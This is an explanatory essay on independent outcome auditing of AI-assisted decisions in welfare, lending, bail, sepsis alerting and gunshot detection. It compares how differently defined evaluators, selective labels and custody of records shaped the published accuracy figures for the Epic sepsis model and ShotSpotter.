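# Independent outcome auditing of high-risk AI-assisted decisions

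## What an outcome audit of an AI-assisted decision examines

An outcome audit examines what a set of decisions led to and measures it against a stated standard of what should have happened. When software helps make the decisions, the audit still concerns the people affected, such as patients, benefit claimants, job applicants and defendants awaiting trial. Most reviews of AI systems test the model or check the organisation's paperwork, and both can look fine even when people get wrong decisions.

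Ruth Hale, 58, has a back condition that comes and goes. In March she phones a public agency to claim a disability benefit. She tells the clerk she works about ten hours in a good week and none in a bad one. The form has room for only one number, so the clerk types 10. Overnight, a supplier's software combines the form with tax records and gives the claim a risk score of 81 out of 100. Claims that score above 70 go to a queue for closer checks. A caseworker with forty files to close that day reads the score and a one-line reason (hours inconsistent with stated condition) and refuses the claim. He has no link to the recording of the call. The refusal letter, generated from a template, cites insufficient evidence. Ruth appeals, and in October a tribunal listens to the recording and awards the benefit. By then she has fallen behind on her rent and lost her flat.

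The *decision chain* is the full sequence from first data entry to final effect, including review and appeal. A *handoff* is a point in that chain where information or authority passes from one person, system or organisation to another. Ruth's claim went through six of them before the tribunal ruled: Ruth to clerk, form to software, software to caseworker, caseworker to template, letter to Ruth, Ruth to tribunal. The *auditee* is the organisation or system under audit, here the agency and, for the score, its supplier. An *artifact* is any record the audit relies on, and *custody* means who holds that record and who could alter, withhold or delete it. Even in a simple claim, custody is scattered:

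| Step | Artifacts | Custody |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call and form | Recording; form with "10" in the hours box | Call-centre contractor; agency |
| Risk score | Input data, score, model version, log | Supplier |
| Refusal | Case note | Agency |
| Letter | Copy of the letter | Agency and Ruth |
| Appeal | Hearing file and ruling | Tribunal |
| Later outcome | Rent arrears, loss of the flat | Landlord |

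Someone then has to judge from these records whether each decision was right or wrong. The *evaluator* that makes this judgement consists of the definition of an error, the rules for handling data, the code, and the people who apply them. The term does not mean the auditing firm as such. One evaluator might count a refusal as wrong when a tribunal reverses it. Another might have two adjudicators who have never seen the score review the whole file, including the recording. The two evaluators could produce very different error rates for the same thousand refusals.

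This is why the standard has to be stated. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The two sides could reach opposite conclusions from the same data because they measured fairness differently. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool discriminated against Black defendants because its false alarms fell more heavily on them. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group.

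In ordinary use, a high-risk decision is one where a mistake can cause someone to lose their health, income, home or liberty. In law, the term applies to listed uses. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), those listed in the EU's AI Act include systems for social welfare, hiring, education, healthcare and law enforcement.

### What other checks can miss

A model evaluation tests the software on cases with known answers, usually before anyone relies on it. Vadlamani and colleagues object that a deployed system is rarely one model working alone; data collection, other software and human users all shape the result. Even if the supplier had tested its model on 10,000 old claims and found the ranking almost perfect, that test would not have checked whether the "10" on Ruth's form was true.

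A usable score does not guarantee better decisions either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a risk score that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge received the recommendation in a random subset of hearings. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in just under 25% of those cases, compared with about 30% of cases where the judge did not receive it, so the score had some influence. But only an examination of the decisions themselves could show that the judge's misclassification rate, which counts both needless bail and mistaken release, did not improve.

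A compliance audit compares conduct with rules, policies or a published standard. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's governance processes and documents but not the behaviour of any deployed system, as *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out. Similarly, in its safety framework as it stood in 2025, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Ruth's agency could easily pass such a review, because the form was complete, the caseworker had his training certificate, and the letter went out on time.

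In live human oversight, designated people monitor a system as it runs and intervene when something looks wrong. In Ruth's case, the overseer was the caseworker. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers often fail to notice errors, and that a badly designed arrangement makes them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. The caseworker, with forty files and no recording, fits that description. He also works one case at a time, so he cannot see that people with fluctuating conditions repeatedly appear in his queue. Gaube and colleagues propose a further layer of oversight in which developers study aggregate results over days or weeks. This is close to an outcome audit, except that the people who redesign the system also judge it.

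Outcome audits also have limits. They take place after the harm, for example after someone has lost a flat. A thousand files may be too few to reveal a rare harm, and auditors cannot tell from a count of wrong refusals alone which step caused them. An agency would be reckless to skip model testing and wait for outcomes instead.

### Three requirements

People should trust an outcome audit only to the extent that its evaluator was built separately from the system, the auditee cannot alter or withhold artifacts, and the audit covers the handoffs.

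The simplest way for an audit to get the evaluator wrong is to take it from the system being audited. Suppose the agency defines a correct refusal as one where the score was above 70 and the caseworker followed procedure. Ruth's refusal then counts as correct, along with every other refusal like it, and the error rate is zero by definition.

In 2019 and 2020, the auditing organisation Eticas examined a national child-welfare model in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who describe the audit without naming the country, write that officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. The model actually predicted entry into a protection programme that separates children from their families, a target chosen because the model could predict it better than the alternatives. Many children suffer serious harm and never enter such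 a programme, so an evaluator that adopts the same target will count the model's failure to flag them as a success. The headline figure also made the model look better than it was. The model had an area under the curve of 0.94, which measures how reliably it ranks true cases above the rest, but at the threshold that triggered alerts it caught only 73% of the children whom the authorities did separate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for auditing the leading AI companies, recommends more generally that auditors be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, rather than merely validate those a company has already picked.

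An audit can fail simply because an artifact is missing. The agency might choose fifty cases for the auditor that do not include Ruth's, or the call centre might delete its recordings after ninety days, leaving the "10" as the only evidence of what she said. A *tamper-evident record* lets someone other than its holder detect any later change, but it does not help with records that the holder never hands over. For those, an auditor needs a *declared scope*, a statement of whether the observation was complete, which population it came from and what the auditee left out.

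When the audited system is software, the auditee can answer a query with the wrong output. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used 1,500 small classifiers to simulate an auditor trying to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. An auditee can also refuse access outright. When Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records about the same person, it could not get access, and it published its method and human rights findings instead. The auditee's side can also withhold an audit's findings. The institutions that commissioned the child-welfare audit received the report in March 2020 and never released it.

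An audit can meet both of those requirements and still fail Ruth if it looks only at the scoring step. The score followed correctly from the 10 on the form, the caseworker acted on the score, and the letter reported his decision. The information about the weeks with no work was lost in the handoffs between people and systems. *Handoff coverage* is the share of a chain's handoffs, and of the cases passing through each, that the audit could check. There is little research on this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing how the parts of AI systems fit together, found that over 66% of the audits it covered were concepts or proposals, and that most had no external, independent auditor.

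### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender receives 100 applications, approves 60 and refuses 40. Of the 60 borrowers, 54 repay and 6 default. The lender can truthfully report that 90% of its approved borrowers repaid, but it doesn't know whether the 40 refused applicants would have. It made 6 mistakes in 100 decisions if all 40 would have defaulted, and 46 if all 40 would have repaid.

This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision itself determines which cases have visible outcomes. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will come back for the hearing only if the judge lets the defendant go. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that hiring works the same way, since an employer sees a candidate's performance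 only after hiring them. If a benefits agency refuses 1,000 claimants, 100 appeal and the tribunal reverses 40 of the refusals, the agency can report that 4% of its refusals proved wrong, even though nobody has looked at the other 900.

D'Amour (2025), who once advised a small-loans company on this gap in the data, observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the visible mistakes (loans that default) mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones (refusals of people who would have repaid) mostly hurt the applicant. An audit that counts only recorded outcomes will therefore include the lender's losses and miss the applicants'.

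It also makes a new model hard to judge from old records. Suppose a model would have approved 50 of the lender's 60 borrowers, of whom 48 repaid and 2 defaulted, and refused the other 10, of whom 6 repaid. On these 60 people, the model makes 8 mistakes and the loan officers make 6. But the model would also have approved 20 people whom the officers refused. If all 20 would have repaid, the model makes 18 fewer mistakes than the officers overall; if all 20 would have defaulted, it makes 22 more. Further analysis of the same records can't narrow that range without an assumption about those 20 people.

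Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that when chance determines which cases come with a recommendation, one can measure how much the recommendation changes the error rate, even though the error rate itself stays unknown. Suppose 200 loan applications are split at random into two groups of 100. Officers without the model approve 60 of their 100, and 6 of those borrowers default. Officers with the model also approve 60, and 4 default. Each group should contain about the same number, D, of people who would default if they got a loan.

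- Without the model, the officers refused D − 6 future defaulters, so 40 − (D − 6) = 46 − D of their refusals went to people who would have repaid. Adding the 6 bad loans gives 52 − D mistakes.
- With the model, the same steps give 44 − D mistaken refusals and 4 bad loans, or 48 − D mistakes.

D cancels, leaving 4 fewer mistakes per 100 decisions with the model, though in groups this small a gap of 4 could be luck. The method assumes that the recommendation affects the applicant only through the officer's decision. The calculation also treats a bad loan and a mistaken refusal as equally serious, which the applicant may dispute.

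An outcome audit has to record what happened to people and separately judge each decision on what the decision-maker knew or should have known. Even complete outcome data would not be enough, because a decision can be right or wrong regardless of how it turns out. An officer who lends to a well-qualified applicant has decided correctly even if the borrower falls ill and defaults. If a cousin had paid Ruth's rent until October, she would have kept her flat, but the refusal would have been just as wrong. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) sets out a test that applies this distinction to medicine. Clinical AI systems work through hospital records in stages, with only the evidence available at each point, and a language model that does not know which system it is grading rates every decision for validity and potential harm. The test counts the cases where the final diagnosis is acceptable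 but a decision along the way was potentially unsafe. Clinicians would need to check the ratings, but the design is still right for an outcome audit because it assesses each decision as well as the final diagnosis.

### The case for insiders

People who run such systems have a serious objection to outside audits. Insiders know the system better. They know which database field nobody has filled in properly since the last software update, and colleagues speak to them candidly. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, adds that this familiarity allows better-informed tests and direct experiments with remedies. Internal audit is also an established profession. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a function that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to internal information. Outsiders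 need money, months of work and access to the files, which in Ruth's case means her medical history. Companies also fear exposing their trade secrets. According to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a US government report on AI accountability, pressure to publish internal reviews can even make them less thorough.

Part of this objection is weaker than it looks. In another of their simulations, Goyal and colleagues had an auditor estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the model. The models were small and the data synthetic, so the result is only suggestive. If it carries over, an auditor checking whether an agency treats two groups differently would not need most of the supplier's secrets. The privacy problem would get harder, though, because the auditor would most need the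 case records.

Even a modest set of records can reveal differences in a system's accuracy between groups. Eticas used 2,874 records from one hospital to audit Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is deteriorating. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that, among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 67.9% of the men it flagged and 39.3% of the women. The developer supplied the records, so the reliability of this finding depends on their quality.

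Internal auditors in government agencies may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Better access cannot fix these problems. When two checks miss the same fault for the same reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*, the second check adds little. If the agency's reviewers also work from the form and never from the recording, they will agree with the caseworker about Ruth every time. Incentives can also weaken internal audits. Bogen describes organisations that choose the tests most likely to make them look good, and cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations.

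Internal and outside audits can still complement each other. NTIA regards self-assessment as the usual starting point for an independent evaluation, and Gomez and colleagues favour an arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access to sensitive material. At Ruth's agency, the internal team could sample refusals every week, trace the errors to the hours box and get the form changed within a month, which is faster than any outsider would be. An outside auditor could draw a separate sample from the complete list of claims, and could also run a *back-check*, a repeat measurement by a second party to test whether the first auditor reported truthfully. If the internal team found 3 wrong refusals in a batch of 50 files and the outsider found 11 in the same 50, the agency would have to look into both the wrong refusals and why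 its own reviewers missed eight of them.

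## A hospital sepsis alert tested against an independent definition of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but doctors have no definitive test for it and often can't recognize it while it is developing. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, sells a model meant to detect sepsis early. The original Epic Sepsis Model calculates a score from 0 to 100 at regular intervals (every 20 minutes at one large hospital) using vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medication. Staff receive an alert when the score crosses a threshold that the hospital sets.

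Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This means the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis model, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They tested the model's scores against a definition of sepsis that Epic had not written, using about 38,500 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the university's medical centre, between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%, and that at the threshold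 Michigan Medicine had adopted, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients, caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and was right in 12% of its alerts. That works out at roughly 6,900 hospitalisations with an alert, about 6,100 of them without sepsis, while some 1,700 patients with sepsis got no alert in time.

### How the two evaluators differed

An evaluator of a sepsis alert must first decide which patients had sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). In that account, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the Michigan study, objected that billing differs between hospitals and even between departments. The Michigan team used a definition that a computer can apply to the medical record itself and that is closer to those of Medicare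 and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), combined the Medicare and CDC definitions. Under the Medicare definition, as that study explains it, a patient has sepsis once two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever and a fast pulse, and one sign of organ dysfunction appear within six hours of one another.

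The evaluator also needs a time of onset to check whether an alert came before it. Epic set onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. This made clinicians' behaviour the standard for a tool that was supposed to improve on it. If nobody notices that a patient has sepsis, nobody treats her for it and the hospital never bills for it, so in Epic's data she doesn't have sepsis. The evaluator would then count an alert for her as a false alarm and the lack of one as a correct result.

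Researchers then have to choose which scores to count, because a patient who stays three days receives more than 200. They usually keep the highest score before some cut-off, since that score would have set off an alert. The 2021 validation set the cut-off at the moment the patient met the definition of sepsis, but it could also be the patient's discharge or the first sign that a doctor is already treating sepsis.

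Finally, the same event can affect both the score and the outcome label, which records who had sepsis and when. The original model took antibiotics as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score and, under Epic's definition, also marks the onset of sepsis. Data scientists call this *leakage*, because the inputs contain information about the outcome. The outside researchers' definition reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because it used CDC criteria that also depend partly on antibiotic treatment.

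### Alerts that come after the doctor has acted

The effect of the cut-off is easiest to see in one invented patient, at a hospital where a score of 6 triggers an alert.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Patient arrives with a cough and a fever | 2 |
| 10:00 | Doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 3 |
| 10:20 | Model picks up the orders and the alert fires | 8 |
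| 11:30 | Laboratory results complete the definition of sepsis | 9 |
| Next day | Patient is in intensive care | 40 |

The doctor ordered antibiotics at 10:00 and the alert fired at 10:20, so she learned nothing from it. An evaluation that counts every score until discharge still records a success. One that stops at 11:30 also records a success and credits the model with 70 minutes' warning. Only an evaluation that stops at 10:00 records a miss.

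*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) had already found something similar in a study of 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado. One of the authors worked for Epic, and the team identified sepsis from diagnosis codes. The model's AUC was 0.73, better than that of the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model reached its alert threshold a median of 7 hours after staff had drawn the first lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The team noted that the model did not run in the emergency departments, which may explain some of the delay.

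Kamran and colleagues tested the timing directly by changing only the cut-off. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of treatment.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
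| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the definition and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks better than Epic claimed with the most generous cut-off, but ranks patients no better than chance with the strictest. The middle row shows the cut-off usually used in research. Its scores can still reflect the doctor's suspicion, because in 84.8% of the sepsis cases a sign of treatment came before the patient met the definition. The blood culture order mattered most. The AUC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before that order, compared with 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the order for fluids. Clinicians may order a culture because they strongly suspect that sepsis is coming.

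Early predictions are harder, which could explain part of the fall. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the definition. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This fall of 0.09 suggests that more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 came from predicting earlier with less information, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians had done.

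The reason makes little difference to a patient, since the alert is equally late. The strictest cut-off may be too strict, though. A doctor who orders a lactate test has not necessarily recognised sepsis, and an alert between that test and the first antibiotic could still help. When the researchers instead used the start of antibiotics or fluids as the cut-off, the AUC was 0.55, still poor.

### Epic's reply, and the differences between hospitals

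Epic disputed the 2021 results. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had ignored the tuning each hospital must do before going live. It also said they had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one and see fewer false alarms. Epic also denied keeping the model secret, telling Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

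The point about the threshold is fair about false alarms. But the choice of threshold doesn't explain the poor AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds, and a higher threshold would have caught fewer than the 33% of cases that the alert caught. Michigan Medicine's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

Epic added that, in real time, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers reported that the model picked up only 7% of patients with sepsis whom a clinician had missed. Since 183 is 7% of 2,552, both sides seem to be describing the same patients. That is about one patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Whether this benefit justifies the alerts depends on how much staff time and unnecessary antibiotic use the other 37 would lead to, and on whether anyone would have acted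 on the useful one.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. The difference in results may also reflect Michigan Medicine's unusually complicated patients, not only the definition and timing of sepsis. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine other hospitals, described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, more cancer and more simultaneous illnesses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied a single definition of sepsis at four health systems and still obtained AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.65 to 0.84.

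Changing the hospital can move the AUC by as much as the gap between Epic's figure and the Michigan team's. Nobody can tell from those two figures how much of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis and how much from the patients. The comparison by Kamran and colleagues is better evidence that the evaluator matters, because the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.47 while the hospital, the patients and the scores stayed the same.

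### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train or adjust on their own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing-based label with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the first model.

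The new version is better. A 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients, found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the original. Wong and colleagues then studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own range, which its staff gave the researchers in a video meeting, was 0.83 to 0.86. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, and where the model was right, its median lead over the clinicians was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

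False alarms remain common. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Those figures count each patient's stay once, but staff receive alerts one at a time and would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* argues that most validations of such models are not comprehensive, and that many evaluate them only at the patient level.

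One rule in the 2026 evaluator came from the developer, Epic, which advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour before having a blood count. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, with the largest loss at Michigan. Because the paper reports the exclusion, readers can calculate that a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan would have caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

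In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, compared with 95 using the new version.

### Rerunning an evaluator and rebuilding one

An auditor who reruns the auditee's evaluator repeats the calculation with the same definition, the same rules for handling data and perhaps the same code. This can expose a programming error, a miscounted table or a convenient choice of cases. With the original sepsis model, a rerun might have reproduced Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83 exactly, which would have checked Epic's arithmetic. But Epic claimed that the model could help staff find patients they would otherwise miss, and a label built from bills and clinicians' actions could not test that. Testing that claim required people to decide for themselves what sepsis was, when it began and which alerts came early enough to matter.

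By this standard, the revised model's good results come from a test that was only partly independent. The researchers, hospitals and patients were independent of Epic, but the definition was not entirely independent, because Epic trained the model to predict Sepsis-3 and Wong and colleagues then tested it against Sepsis-3. If that definition puts the onset too late or leaves out a kind of patient, the training and the test contain the same error. Two AI evaluators can agree on a wrong answer for a similar reason.

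*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Across 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, 5,832 patients had sepsis by Sepsis-3, 3,881 by the CDC's definition and 2,366 by one based on Medicare's. The AUCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The ranking of patients held up reasonably well under definitions that Epic had not trained the model on, which is more reassuring than a second test on Sepsis-3 would have been.

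Their check on timing is harder to interpret. They report that the model did no worse on Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the orders for cultures and antibiotics, but this cut-off could hardly have changed anything because their version of Sepsis-3 sets onset at the time of the culture or the antibiotics. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC dropped to 0.75, although a measure of how often high scores were right went up. An AUC of 0.75 is far better than the original model's 0.47 at Michigan, but the drop leaves some doubt about how much the model adds before a doctor starts to worry.

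### Where the outsiders' definition can fail

A definition of sepsis built independently of the alert can still be wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using vignettes from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert two hours before the patient met that definition would count as early in a validation, but it would come five hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started antibiotics.

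As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, Sepsis-3 identifies a suspected infection from a culture and antibiotics, so it misses patients whose sepsis nobody ever treated. Epic's definition, based on billing data, also misses these patients, who could benefit most from an alert.

A live alert can make itself look correct by prompting staff to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, since those orders supply half of what Sepsis-3 requires. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results, though the rate of sepsis at their sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians.

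Wong and colleagues treat physician chart review as the standard for judging automated definitions. An auditor could have doctors who haven't seen the scores read a random sample of charts, including those of patients with no alert, no antibiotics and no sepsis diagnosis. This is slow and expensive, and doctors will disagree about some charts, but it could reveal missed cases that a computer search for treatment can't find.

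An outcome audit would also need to check whether patients did better, and the evidence on that is thin. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the original model. Cull and colleagues reported in 2023 that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital introduced an alert based on the original model. Dutta and colleagues caution that this study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that a hospital on the lookout for sepsis may record more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis one year, of whom 20 die. The next year the numbers are the same, except that staff also record 50 patients with mild sepsis whom they would previously have missed, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alert has not saved anyone.

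## Gunshot detection: who holds the recordings and who counts the errors

The sepsis researchers could test Epic's model against their own definition because their hospitals held both the scores and the patients' charts. In gunshot detection, a company holds the recordings and the police hold the results of each search for evidence, and none of the audits below had both.

ShotSpotter is a network of outdoor microphones that SoundThinking runs for police departments. The company was itself called ShotSpotter until April 2023. It sent police departments 200,876 alerts in 2025, according to SoundThinking (2026).

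When several sensors pick up a bang, software calculates where it came from and how likely it is to be gunfire. It discards sounds such as helicopters and sends the rest to a reviewer at the company, who listens to the recordings, looks at the waveforms and decides whether to alert the police. The whole process is supposed to take less than a minute. In Chicago, a police analyst then passed the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which dispatched officers to search the area and recorded what they reported. If prosecutors later bring a case, they can ask the company for a forensic report and an expert witness.

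| Step | Artifacts | Custody |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Raw audio, sensor locations, calibration logs | Company |
| Classification | Software's label, reviewer's decision, later changes | Company |
| Alert | Time, coordinates, address, number of shots, audio clip | Company and police |
| Search | Dispatch record, result code, reports of people stopped | City and police |
| Complaint about an alert | Error report; conclusion on whether it was an error | Police; company |
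| Prosecution | Forensic report, testimony | Company, lawyers and court |

### The company's 97%

SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of 97% and a false-alert rate of 0.5%. It commissioned Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm, to check these claims, and the results appear in *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). For 2022, when SoundThinking sent 270,367 alerts, the firm calculated an accuracy of 97.63% and a false-alert rate of 0.36%, or about 970 false alerts.

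An error enters this count only if a police department reports it and the company then confirms it. The company reviews each report and decides whether it sent a false alert, missed a shooting, placed a shooting more than 25 metres from where it happened, or made no error. If officers find an empty street and don't tell the company, the alert counts as correct.

The consultants knew that some departments rarely report errors. The accuracy rate fell by less than 1% when they removed the departments that reported least, and also when they instead assumed that these departments had reported as often as the one at the 10th percentile and that every extra report was a real error. Because these checks only compare departments with one another, they would reveal under-reporting by a few departments but not under-reporting common to most of them.

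There is some evidence of such a habit in New York. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, from June 2024, reports that officers classed 47 of 940 alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, for example because they came from firecrackers. That is 5%, about fourteen times the rate in the company's figures. June 2023 may have been an unusually bad month, but at that pace New York alone would produce over 560 false alerts a year, more than half the total the consultants counted for all of the company's customers in 2022.

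Missed shootings are even harder to count. The company usually learns of one only when the police do, often from a 911 call. It regularly cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported. If that is right, most of the gunfire that the sensors miss goes unreported too. The estimate came from ShotSpotter data, so some of the gunfire it counted as unreported may have been false alerts.

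The system may also discourage the calls that would reveal its misses. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) cites a St. Louis study that found about 30% fewer 911 calls about gunshots after the sensors were installed. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) describes a similar finding in Detroit. With fewer calls, the police know of fewer misses, so the accuracy rate can rise even if the sensors don't improve.

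New York's contract did not count false alerts as errors. The company's score was the number of alerts divided by the number of alerts plus known misses, and the target was 90%. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts and missed or wrongly dismissed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts that month, all for firecrackers, it would have scored 270 out of 300, or 90%, and met the target.

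### What the police found

The Chicago Inspector General examined what police recorded after responding to alerts. Between January 2020 and May 2021, the city sent officers to 50,176 alerts, and in 4,556 cases they recorded a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded result. If all 8,346 alerts without a result had involved a gun crime, the share would have been 26%. The Inspector General's count includes up to 8,379 records that the city had tagged as duplicates. If these are largely the same records as those without a result, as the similar totals suggest, 10.9% is the fairer figure.

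In New York, the Comptroller's auditors found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in each of eight sampled months. The police counted a shooting as confirmed if they had physical evidence, video, a witness, a victim or an arrest, or if someone had reported it to 911. In June 2023 they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts. Another 771 were unconfirmed, meaning officers found too little evidence to say whether anyone had fired a gun.

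| Measurement | Population and denominator | What counts as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 2022 | 270,367 alerts to all customers, plus shootings reported as missed | A false alert, miss or wrong location that a customer reported and the company accepted | 97.63% accurate |
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 dispatched alerts, or the 41,830 with a recorded result | Not an error measure; counts alerts with no recorded gun crime as producing no evidence | 9.1% or 10.9% with evidence |
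| New York, June 2023 | 940 alerts | Not confirmed by the first investigation, whether unfounded or simply unproven | 13% confirmed |

SoundThinking objects to treating the remaining alerts as false. The company's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* points out that a gunman may pick up his shell casings, witnesses may leave, and officers may arrive late or search briefly. It adds that the alert is itself evidence of gunfire, because it comes with a recording. An outsider who listened to the recording could use it as evidence of gunfire, but the company can't prove that its reviewers are right by citing the alerts they approved.

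The New York police made the related objection that the audit counted only the first result of each alert. An alert that is unconfirmed on the night may turn out to be a shooting once detectives find a video or a victim. The auditors replied that the police didn't track later confirmations, so nobody could say how many there were.

Both kinds of figure can be correct and still show little about how many alerts were for gunfire. Imagine two cities that each receive 100 alerts. In the first, 90 are for gunfire and 10 for firecrackers, while in the second, 30 are for gunfire and 70 for firecrackers. In each city, officers find evidence of 12 shootings and report one false alert to the company. Leaving missed shootings aside, the company's method gives 99% accuracy in both cities, and the Inspector General's gives 12%. The company's method counts firecrackers as successes unless someone reports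 the error, and the Inspector General's leaves out gunfire when officers find no evidence of it.

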